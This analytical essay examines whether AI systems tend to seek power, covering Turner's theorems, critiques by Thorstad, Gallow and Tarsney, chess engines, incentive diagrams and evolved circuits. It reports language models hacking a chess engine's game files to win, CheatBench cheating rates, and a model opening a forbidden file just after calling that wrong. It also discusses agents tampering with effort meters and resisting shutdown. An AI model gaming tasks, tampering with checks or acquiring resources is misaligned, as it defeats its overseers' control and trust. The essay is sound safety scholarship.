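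One agent in the small world accepts any lasting state with a reward of at least 1 and picks at random among the acceptable ones. Two of the three lasting states have a reward of 1, and the other has 0. If shutdown has the 0, the agent always stays on. If one of the rooms has it, the agent stays on half the time. Averaged over the three possible arrangements, the agent stays on two thirds of the time, and no arrangement makes shutdown more likely than staying on. Even an agent that minimizes its reward avoids shutdown two times in three, because the lowest reward is equally likely to be on any of the three states. But the theorems don't cover a robot mower that returns to its dock at dusk under every setting, because changing its settings doesn't retarget it.

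Turner initially thought these results had alarming implications. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He estimated about a 70 percent chance that AI not aligned with human interests would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

Later that year, he argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained with rewards need not pursue reward. Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the behaviour, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot may eventually work out what the button does. But pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and collect less trash, so a robot that has come to care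 about trash has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner had two answers to the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. First, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximize it. Second, if a robot gets reward only for reaching a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Some theorems guarantee an optimal policy, but only for learners that explore far more thoroughly than real ones do. Turner wrote that, by the logic of these theorems, an agent would have to cross the world to take cocaine simply because the reward there is high.

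If Turner is right, the 2021 theorems describe policies that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. He has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment and said he misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking. He thinks better of his paper with Tadepalli because it doesn't depend on optimal behaviour. His essay doesn't rule out power-seeking. In a footnote, Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the AI would probably want to control the button anyway, so that nobody could change its values. The incentive to seek power would then come from the goals the system has learned rather than from its reward.

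Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind studied learned goals in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent will probably avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. The counting argument can apply here because training only partly determines how the agent values situations it has never met. The result's relevance to real systems depends on whether training favours some of the remaining goals over others, and we can't find that out by counting them.

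### Whether counting goals predicts anything

Thorstad thinks it usually doesn't. He divides the convergence thesis into three claims of increasing strength. *Goal realization* means that power would help achieve many goals. *Goal pursuit* means that many agents will seek power. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* means that they will seek so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe need the strongest claim, and Thorstad finds no support for it in the theorems. An agent that avoids shutdown may have a benign reason, such as continuing to save whales.

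This is right about agents in general, but the gap is smaller for an indifferent optimizer, because people's losses don't count against its plans. How much power it would seek is still an open question, since its objective may stop benefiting from more resources long before people run short. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they place modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere, a reason for restraint that an indifferent machine would lack.

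Thorstad's cleverest objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely inside the network but never leave it. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. In the small world, a Dreamland of 98 states in place of shutdown would hold the best state 98 times in 100. If defenders of the theorem accept this, engineers can easily remove the danger by giving the agent a Dreamland. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see 98 ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. But then the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the prediction that it would avoid shutdown was based on that number.

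I don't see how the theorem alone can avoid this problem. A defender could count states as different only when the objective treats them differently, which seems sensible, since an objective about paperclips gives every sheep the same score. But someone then has to say which objectives are realistic, and the theorem was supposed to work without that information. Dreamland is less convincing as a safety measure. It runs by itself in the model, but a real one would need electricity for as long as the agent wanted to stay, and the agent might want to secure the supply before going in.

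Thorstad's other objection is that permuting an agent's values doesn't affect what the agent does, because it acts on the values it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers describes a person who likes robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 permutations rank some crime highest, but he is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They noted that some permutations might be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. They added only that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

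The count is a reasonable guide only to the extent that we don't know how a system got its goals. It is least reliable where training has shaped those goals most directly, and more reliable for the unfamiliar situations that Krakovna and Kramár studied.

### What language models understand about morality

Thorstad also argues that today's systems are unlikely to acquire the extreme goals in the classic stories. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave this goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It replied that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad concludes that a system with this much moral understanding is much less likely to exploit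 a badly worded instruction.

Thorstad concedes that simpler systems do learn the wrong goals. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an agent to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and in a new environment it destroyed the forest. He points out that these examples rely on very simple systems, and he expects broad training on human text to make such mistakes rarer and smaller.

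A chat reply is weak evidence for this. It shows that the model can produce the right moral judgment when asked, but not that the judgment would govern its actions during a long task with tools and a measurable target. In his dissertation, Turner replied to a similar argument that an AI may know what people wanted and still not do it if its objective rewards something else. Thorstad is more convincing in saying that developers no longer have to write a goal as a single formula, so a mistake in a formula is no longer the obvious way for a capable system to go wrong.

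Thorstad's argument also depends on the understanding of people that a system acquires from human text. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted systems trained to know as little as possible about people. Such a system would find it harder to manipulate people, but it would also lack the understanding that Thorstad relies on for protection.

### Random desires and near-absolute power

Even if a machine's goals are effectively random, it may not seek survival and resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly selected desires. He found that she leans toward choices that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and give her more choices later. He did not find a similar lean toward survival or resources.

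If Sia has *N* choices, Gallow's "bias" toward one of them means only that she picks it with a probability above 1/*N*. With a hundred choices, that probability could be little more than one percent. Gallow finds no bias toward survival because Sia's desires cover worlds in which she dies early or never existed. In an online discussion, Gallow explained that people can want never to have been born, and that Sia's goal "can be achieved even if she's not around." Her reluctance to change her desires also gives her no reason to stay alive, since dying doesn't change them.

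Gallow's weakest assumption is that we can't infer anything about how well one world satisfies Sia from how well another does. Real goals are rarely like that. An agent that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably like one with 1,001 almost as much or slightly more, and extra steel is useful to such an agent in a way that it isn't to Sia.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a problem with the word "promote". On one natural account, resources promote an agent's goal if they raise the probability of success, but this account needs a baseline for comparison. Buying a lottery ticket makes you more likely to get rich than doing nothing, but less likely than spending the same hour working on a good business idea. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor a rival one based on fit can support the frightening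 conclusions. The objection affects Bostrom's wording, which refers to increasing the chances that an agent achieves its goal. It has less force against Turner's theorems, which compare the total value of each option and need no separate notion of promotion.

Tarsney agrees with the sceptics that the existing arguments fall short, but he thinks the thesis contains some truth and has tried to state it more generally. He describes each position an agent could reach as a set of available lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every final outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random. Every permutation of them is equally likely, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes.

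If one position offers all the lotteries that another does and some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can extend an agent's range in this way, although he admits that this claim requires quite a bit of idealization.

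Tarsney also reaches a different conclusion from Gallow about survival. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living one could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival never narrows its range of options. Gallow, however, allows Sia to care about existing, and for an agent that does, being alive and doing nothing isn't the same as being dead. For an ordinary objective such as proving a theorem or making paperclips, Tarsney's assumption seems closer to the truth.

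His treatment of information is relevant to systems that start without a model of humans. An agent can always ignore what it learns, so free information never removes a lottery from its options and may add new ones. If knowing about people would help such a system get resources, it has a reason to find out about them, as Shah feared, though that reason can disappear when learning takes time or energy.

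Tarsney then proved that no ranking of positions by power can be both complete and predictive for all random agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants one particular outcome and finds the rest worthless gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose.

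The difficulty fades as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than that, whatever it wants, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome is nearly as good. He therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive for a system that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless the attempt has large downsides or the alternative is already very good. In a world with many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for such control and seeking power is dangerous, the thesis may have little predictive value.

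One agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If a group of friends ordering pizza will all go along with whatever anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. This can happen between people and a machine whose model of the world doesn't include them, if both need the same river and the machine's plan uses all the water.

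## A chess engine that can only output moves

A machine can use up a river only if its actions can affect the river, and many optimizers can affect very little. A chess engine that can only output moves is a good example, and it resembles the machine in Omohundro's best-known warning.

Omohundro (2008) opened his paper on AI drives by asking whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He answered that, without special precautions, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety." In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the argument about shutdown by saying that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it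 is off.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, does none of this. If its operator closes the program while it is winning, it stops. It would play better on a faster computer, but it has no way to get one.

Omohundro could fairly reply that he meant a different kind of machine. In the talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world", and he was describing systems powerful enough to change their own software and hardware. Stockfish shows that a program can search very hard for a win, and play superhuman chess, without any of the behaviour he described, but it doesn't refute a claim about those more powerful systems.

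### How an engine searches

The engine starts with a position, which consists of the piece on each of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, and a few other facts, such as whether each side may still castle. It lists the legal moves. White has 20 at the start of a game and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 ways to play the first two turns and 8,902 ways to play the first three. The engine tries these moves on a board in its memory and follows each sequence to some depth. It then scores the final position to estimate who is winning. Stockfish calculates this score with a small neural network.

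Next, the engine works backwards. Suppose it is comparing moves A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −1 for the engine, and the replies to B lead to +1 and +0.5. A good opponent picks the reply that is worst for the engine, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.5, and the engine plays B. Programmers call this rule *minimax*.

The engine doesn't have to examine every line. If it has already found that B is worth +0.5 and then finds the reply to A that scores −1, it can skip the other reply, because A can't be worth more than −1. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, lets it look further ahead in the same time. It searches one turn deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out. Then it outputs a move such as "e2e4", which names the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to.

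The engine can only output short strings that represent chess moves. No known position allows more than 218 legal moves, and none of them can pay a bill, start another program or lock the door to the server room. The search doesn't evaluate such actions either, because its world model contains only the board and the rules. The engine assigns scores to board positions and has no score for shutdown, so it can't choose a move because it makes shutdown less likely.

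The engine uses processor cores and memory, but its operator decides how much of each it gets. The engine controls how much of its remaining time it spends on a move, but it can't add time to the clock.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from a Utrecht University research project, turned this into a general objection to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, so it is impossible "by definition" for extra computing power to take the program outside it. The post anticipates the reply that someone could widen the search space, and calls it question-begging. It says that if you teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, you shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

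This objection is right about Stockfish, because a faster computer only lets it search the same tree more deeply. But the drone example supports most of Omohundro's argument, since his robot could also act in the world. The objection also relies on the engine testing its moves in a model of the game. A search that tests candidates on physical hardware can benefit from physical effects that nobody modelled, as happened with some evolved circuits.

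### A test for incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provided a formal way to check what a system has reason to influence. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *D* is the agent's decision, *U* is its utility, and *X* is any other variable, such as the amount of money in an account. They then ask whether it would matter to the agent's score if it could choose its effect on *X* separately from all its other effects. If so, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on *X*. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

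E[*U*(*X*_d)] ≠ E[*U*]

Both averages are conditional on what the agent has observed before deciding. *X*_d is the value *X* would have if the agent made an alternative decision *d*. *U*(*X*_d) is the utility when *X* has that value and everything else follows from the agent's actual decision.

Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive is possible if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from *D* through *X* to *U*. In their example, a program recommends posts and scores a point for each click. Posts change the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the program may have an incentive to change opinions. The designers can remove that path by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions no longer affects the score.

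In the diagram for a chess engine, an arrow runs from computing power to the result of the game, because a deeper search wins more often. No arrow runs from the engine's move to its computing power. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, computing power has a positive *value of control*, meaning that the engine would score better if it could set that variable, but the engine has no instrumental control incentive over it, because its moves can't change it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* describes a robot that seeks money for chess books and tutors. A tutor might help the engine too, but it can't get money or hire a tutor by making chess moves.

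The engine has an incentive to influence one thing a person does, the opponent's reply, because its move affects the reply and the reply affects the result. It does this by leaving the opponent with only bad moves, and its search can't find any other way.

A path can be missing because the decision doesn't affect *X* or because *X* doesn't affect the score. In the first case, the system can't change *X* at all. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes the general point that an agent can't cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, without a path from its decision to that outcome. In the second case, the system has no incentive to change *X* but may change it anyway. The parcel program from earlier affects the air outside the school, but it has no incentive to do so because the air doesn't affect its score. The definition of an incentive deliberately leaves out such side effects. An indifferent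 optimizer that needs a river would therefore have an incentive to control the river but none concerning the town downstream, which would still lose its water.

The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on the diagram's. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in such diagrams. This is a serious limitation if someone later connects the system to a new tool.

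### Chess through a command line

Now suppose an agent has to enter its moves through a computer's command line, where it can also run programs and change files. Its objective is still to win, but unlike the engine, it can use commands to affect the software that runs the game, and through that the result.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, tried something like this in early 2025. It told seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine that plays much better than any of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the models had command-line access so that they could enter their moves. They also had a scratchpad for writing out their reasoning. According to TIME, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February, though Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing* mentions only hundreds of matches in total.

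OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its trials and succeeded in 6 percent. In one trial, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game." DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. The other five models didn't try unless the researchers gave them hints, and OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini didn't hack at all.

These rates are approximate because developers change their models without telling anyone, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish told TIME. The researchers left out higher rates from earlier o1-preview runs because the rates later dropped, possibly after OpenAI tightened the model's safeguards. R1's rate is probably an underestimate, because heavy demand had overloaded its service and left the model less time to reason. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which summarizes the study, also includes o3,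 which wasn't on TIME's list, among the models that interfered with the game.

Stockfish and o1-preview were trying to win the same games, but only o1-preview had actions that could change the software running them. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two have almost nothing else in common. Access to the software made cheating possible, but most of the models with that access left it alone. The experiment is also weak evidence about resource acquisition, because cheating at a game is very different from taking money or computers that people need.

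Newer models still behave this way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models from all the leading AI companies exploit flaws in how a task is set up. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems, substantially increased this behaviour, and models did it more when they put more effort into reasoning. Standard precautions applied while the models were running didn't fully eliminate it.

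The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench benchmark leaves an existing solution where the model can find it and doesn't expressly forbid using it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 48.2 percent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a range from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok, so the two articles probably describe different versions of the benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated on 5 percent of certain game tasks but on 100 percent of knowledge-work tasks such as writing reports, so a model that plays chess fairly may still cheat at other kinds of tasks.

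Thorstad claims that language models are much less prone to exploit badly specified goals because they understand morality. One CheatBench episode bears on this claim. A Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them because that would be wrong, then immediately opened the file. This is one anecdote, but it shows a gap between judgment and action that a chat reply can't reveal.

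Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's authors, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. A model can still ignore such an instruction and use the software. An interface that accepts only legal chess moves prevents this whether or not the model follows instructions.

### Whether the interface settles the matter

Turner's theorems on power-seeking start from a fixed set of states and actions, and critics asked who decides what these are. Suppose an agent writes a blog about everything it does, nobody reads it, and we include the blog's text in the state. Then no two histories lead to the same state, and if the blog keeps growing whatever happens, every state leads to equally many others. All states then have the same POWER, and it no longer follows that most objectives favour staying alive.

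In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) replied that we aren't free to choose the decision process, because the agent's design determines what it observes and which actions it can output, and the task determines what happens next. How an agent encodes Pac-Man, for example, is a matter of fact. If it encoded death by the red ghost as an astronomical number of different states, most objectives would favour dying, but it doesn't.

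The encoding can matter a great deal. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Turner accepted that if Pac-Man always ended with the same blank "game over" screen, agents that maximize their average reward would no longer tend to stay alive. The host, Daniel Filan, said he didn't expect smart agents to behave like that. Turner agreed that average-reward maximizers were a poor model in this case and suggested considering agents that discount the future slightly.

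Critics also replied that the choice has only moved from the decision process to the interface. Turner's position is stronger than theirs for systems that already exist, because anyone can check what Stockfish, for example, receives and outputs. But if nobody has built the system yet, we have to guess its interface before we can apply the theorems, and that guess may determine the result.

A sales chatbot is a harder case. Suppose it sends one of two messages at each of three steps, which gives eight possible transcripts. Whichever message it sends first, four transcripts remain. Across all possible objectives that score transcripts, neither first message has an advantage, and nothing in the outside world changes what the chatbot can send next. By the theorems' standards, it has no tendency to seek power. But its developer probably wants it to maximize what the customer pays, which depends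 on what the customer does after reading the messages. Some messages might persuade customers to do things that are bad for them or for others.

A theorem about most objectives can't rule out harm from a particular one. The chatbot and Stockfish both output short strings, but the chatbot's score depends on how people respond, while Stockfish's search evaluates only board positions.

### When someone builds or runs the output

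The language models in Palisade's experiment also output only text, but other software ran some of that text as commands. Whether a system counts as output-only therefore depends on what people have connected to it, and a model that is harmless in one product can affect many other systems when used in another.

A chess move carries less than eight bits of information, and an observer who knows the rules can check it at a glance. A factory layout may contain millions of numbers, which a construction company turns into pipes and concrete. Imagine a design program that maximizes the predicted output of a steelworks. More cooling water allows more production, so its best layout takes the whole river. The program can't dig a channel itself, but builders following the layout can. Its model has to include the cooling effect of water on steel, but can leave out the town that drinks from the river.

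If the program's score comes entirely from its own simulation, it has no incentive to influence the actual builders, just as the recommender had no incentive to change opinions once it was rewarded for predicted clicks. But the river will still run dry if the builders follow the plan. The town's protection is that an engineer or a planning office can read the layout and refuse it. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits is somewhat reassuring here if the program has no model of its reviewers, but the program can still produce a plan whose total water use nobody thinks to calculate.

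Limiting a system to one kind of output gives even less protection when that output is code. If someone runs the code on a computer with internet access, it can do whatever that computer allows. Code is also harder to review than a layout, because what it does may depend on data that arrives later.

Omohundro said in 2008 that a system intent on improving itself "will treat any barriers as problems to solve." To do that, a system needs a model of the world that includes the barrier, and it needs to be able to take actions that affect the barrier. Stockfish lacks both, though an agent that writes and runs code may have them.

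### Giving the system less to gain

When a system's actions do reach the world, its designers can still limit what it gains from extra resources, for example by giving it a bounded objective. A bound alone doesn't guarantee much, though. o1-preview cheated to win a single game of chess, which is a bounded objective.

Two other proposals limit how hard the system searches for the best plan. A *satisficer* accepts any plan that scores above a threshold. A *quantilizer* ranks a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

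Suppose people asked to beat Stockfish might try any of 10,000 plans, of which ten tamper with the game and win, and 9,990 play fairly and lose. A maximizer tampers, and so does a satisficer that requires a win, because no fair plan wins. A quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent picks at random from the best hundred plans, which are the ten that tamper and ninety that lose, so it tampers one time in ten. In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely to take a harmful action as someone who picks at random from the original collection.

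That is a real improvement on a maximizer, but over twenty independent games the quantilizer would have about an 88 percent chance of tampering at least once. Its safety also depends on how rarely people tamper. The method therefore relies on information about human behaviour, which may be hard to supply for a system that Kumar and Garrabrant would keep ignorant of people. Turner and Tadepalli's results on retargetable agents also showed that accepting "good enough" doesn't generally remove the tendency to seek power.

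Drexler's alternative is to provide AI as a set of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and computing power. Stockfish already works this way. The operator gives it a position, some processor cores and a time limit, and gets back a move. If the move isn't good enough, the operator decides whether to allow a longer search. This works as long as the service can't raise its own limits. That is harder to guarantee when people connect services to each other, because linked design, purchasing and construction services can together take the river.

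A penalty for effort can stop even an agent like Bostrom's, which kept using resources to make sure it had its 32 paperclips. If an agent gets 1 point for success and is already 0.999 certain of it, raising that to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009 to its expected score. If the penalty for the extra effort is 0.01 points, the agent would lose a net 0.0091 points, so it stops. The LessWrong Wiki lists a goal of using as few resources as possible among the rare exceptions to Omohundro's drives, and an effort penalty gives an agent with an ordinary goal a weak version of that one.

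The agent stops only if the penalty for computation is set and measured correctly. Suppose the meter records only work done on the agent's own processor. Running the same checks on someone else's computer might then incur a penalty of just 0.0001, so the agent would gain 0.0008 by taking that computer over. Or the developer might raise the reward for success to 100 points and forget to change the penalty. The extra certainty would then be worth 0.09, nine times the penalty.

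An agent with command-line access might also be able to change the meter itself. There would then be a path from its commands through the meter to its score, and the test for an instrumental control incentive is whether such a path exists. Omohundro described a similar weakness in his chess robot. If its objective is to maximize the value in the register that counts its wins, it can increase that number without playing.

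Even an accurate meter measures what the agent uses, which may have little to do with what people lose. For example, a single command to open a sluice gate could empty a town's reservoir.

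## Evolved circuits that used things no one had modelled

Stockfish searches only a model of its game. Other optimizers test their candidates on real equipment and keep those that score best, so the selected candidates can depend on physical effects that neither the optimizer nor its designers modelled.

The clearest examples come from *hardware evolution*, in which a computer breeds electronic circuits. It starts with random strings of bits, each describing a circuit. It then sets up the circuits, measures how well each one does a task, and makes the next generation by copying the better strings with some mixing and random changes.

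### A chip that told two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first experiment of this kind on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. Thompson used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor. Thompson supplied neither, and many people thought the task couldn't be done that way. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while the slower wave takes a thousandth of a second to repeat.

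Each string's 1,800 bits set what the cells did and how they were connected. A desktop computer loaded 50 strings in turn onto the real chip, played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two or three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

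Thompson then froze cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and estimated that the working circuit used 32 cells. Freezing certain cells made the circuit work worse, severely in one case, even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

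The circuit worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures the chip had been exposed to during the run. When he put a 60-watt bulb next to it, or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output became unsteady. When he loaded the best string onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, although another of the 50 strings was almost perfect there.

The search could only set 1,800 bits, so its action space was as fixed as a chess engine's. But the rules of chess fully determine what a move does, while the effects of these settings depended on how the silicon physically behaved.

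### An oscillator that was partly a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a stranger case. Paul Layzell was trying to evolve a 25-kilohertz *oscillator*, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Designers usually set the timing with a capacitor, but he wanted to do without capacitors because large ones are hard to fit on a chip. His "evolvable motherboard" was a grid of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors to each other in any combination.

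In his first attempts he rewarded only oscillation and got nowhere, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise. The equipment took 20 samples over two milliseconds and calculated

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *f*_min and *f*_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, and *k* is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target. A steady signal at 20 kilohertz gets 80 percent of the possible credit for frequency, wherever it comes from. Layzell had anticipated one outside source, British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 hertz, so a circuit got no credit for any frequency of 60 hertz or below.

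Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency jumped around. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which stayed steady long enough to score well in a two-millisecond test. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose, and it fell again if the person was earthed. This confirms the very high resistance that such an aerial needs, but not the source of the signals. Bird and Layzell said that nearby computers generated them, but described no test of this, such as switching the computers off.

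The real oscillators also depended on odd details of their parts and surroundings. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. In earlier experiments, some circuits used the oscilloscope measuring them as an electrical path to ground, and failed without it.

### Testing in the world and testing in a model

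A candidate circuit's score in a test on real hardware can depend on both the circuit and its surroundings, including a nearby soldering iron. The algorithm only has to compare scores to decide which candidates to copy. It doesn't need a description of the surroundings, and anything in them that affects the score can affect which candidates survive.

A simulator replaces *e* with a model *m* and calculates *S*(*c*, *m*). If *m* contains no radio waves, no circuit can gain by receiving them. Layzell simulated his oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected to find in the hardware, but they didn't oscillate. One circuit that needed the oscilloscope did work in simulation, but only because he already knew to add a resistor in the oscilloscope's place. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolving a new kind of sensor in simulation is practically impossible, because the programmer has to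 decide beforehand what can be sensed.

Searching inside a simulator can still go wrong, but the only loopholes it can find are errors in the simulator. For example, if a model of a cooling system leaves out evaporation, the search may settle on enormous shallow ponds, which do no harm unless someone builds them.

All this makes a system's ignorance a weaker protection. A process that selects on real results can satisfy the third of the five conditions, knowing enough to get the resources, without anything we would normally call knowledge. For example, a factory's software might try thousands of pump settings and keep those that give the highest output. Those settings might lower the water pressure in the next town, even though the software has no concept of a town and no data about one. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal to keep a system ignorant of people wouldn't prevent this.

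### What trial and error has trouble finding

The evolved radio is very different from Minsky's machine. The circuit picked up radio waves that were already there, so nobody lost anything, and it didn't plan to get more of them.

Selection is also bad at finding long plans. Thompson's earlier experiments failed when he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, because selection depends on a series of small improvements. Layzell had to reward noise for the same reason. If a scheme for getting a power station takes ten steps and only the last one raises the score, selection won't favour the first nine. A planner with a good world model can work out such a scheme without trying it. Large AI agents may combine planning with selection, since they can plan and their training then reinforces whatever scored well.

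The number of trials needed is another obstacle. Testing fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations takes 250,000 trials, and no optimizer could try to seize a power station that many times. But a factory can draw slightly more water each week, since each increase helps a little and it can make many of them before anybody complains.

The closest thing to resource acquisition in this literature is an older experiment, from 1958. Gordon Pask passed a limited current through a dish of ferrous sulphate, in which iron threads grew between electrodes. The threads competed for current, and those that lost it tended to dissolve. When the system behaved as he wanted, Pask increased the current. In about half a day he trained one such system to distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. More current helped the system grow even though it had no world model, but Pask controlled the supply.

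### When training rewards a system for changing its own inputs

Thompson's equipment reset the chip before every test so that a circuit couldn't benefit from what an earlier one had left behind. Outside a laboratory, a system's behaviour often changes the data it later receives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) called such a change *auto-induced distributional shift* and studied systems that could gain from it. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

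Designers can try to hide the second option by training the recommender only on its immediate score. Krueger and colleagues asked whether adding an outer loop of training brings the option back. They mostly used *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. By the time the outer loop compares scores, the learners' earlier behaviour has affected their inputs.

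In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best immediate guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but if the other number normally has a variance of 1, it reduces the expected squared error in the next round by 1.

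In another test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Since the inner training counts only the current round, the learner is supposed to defect.

Without an outer loop, learners almost always behaved as intended. With population-based training and large populations, they often gave up immediate reward for later reward, even though the inner training still gave no weight to later reward. A different outer loop, which maximized the total reward over each interval, had the same effect when intervals were longer than one round.

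Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was a single round, which a longer time horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suspected that it was mistaking a correlation for a cause. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good scores. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, made the same mistake in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop, but only when the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured it.

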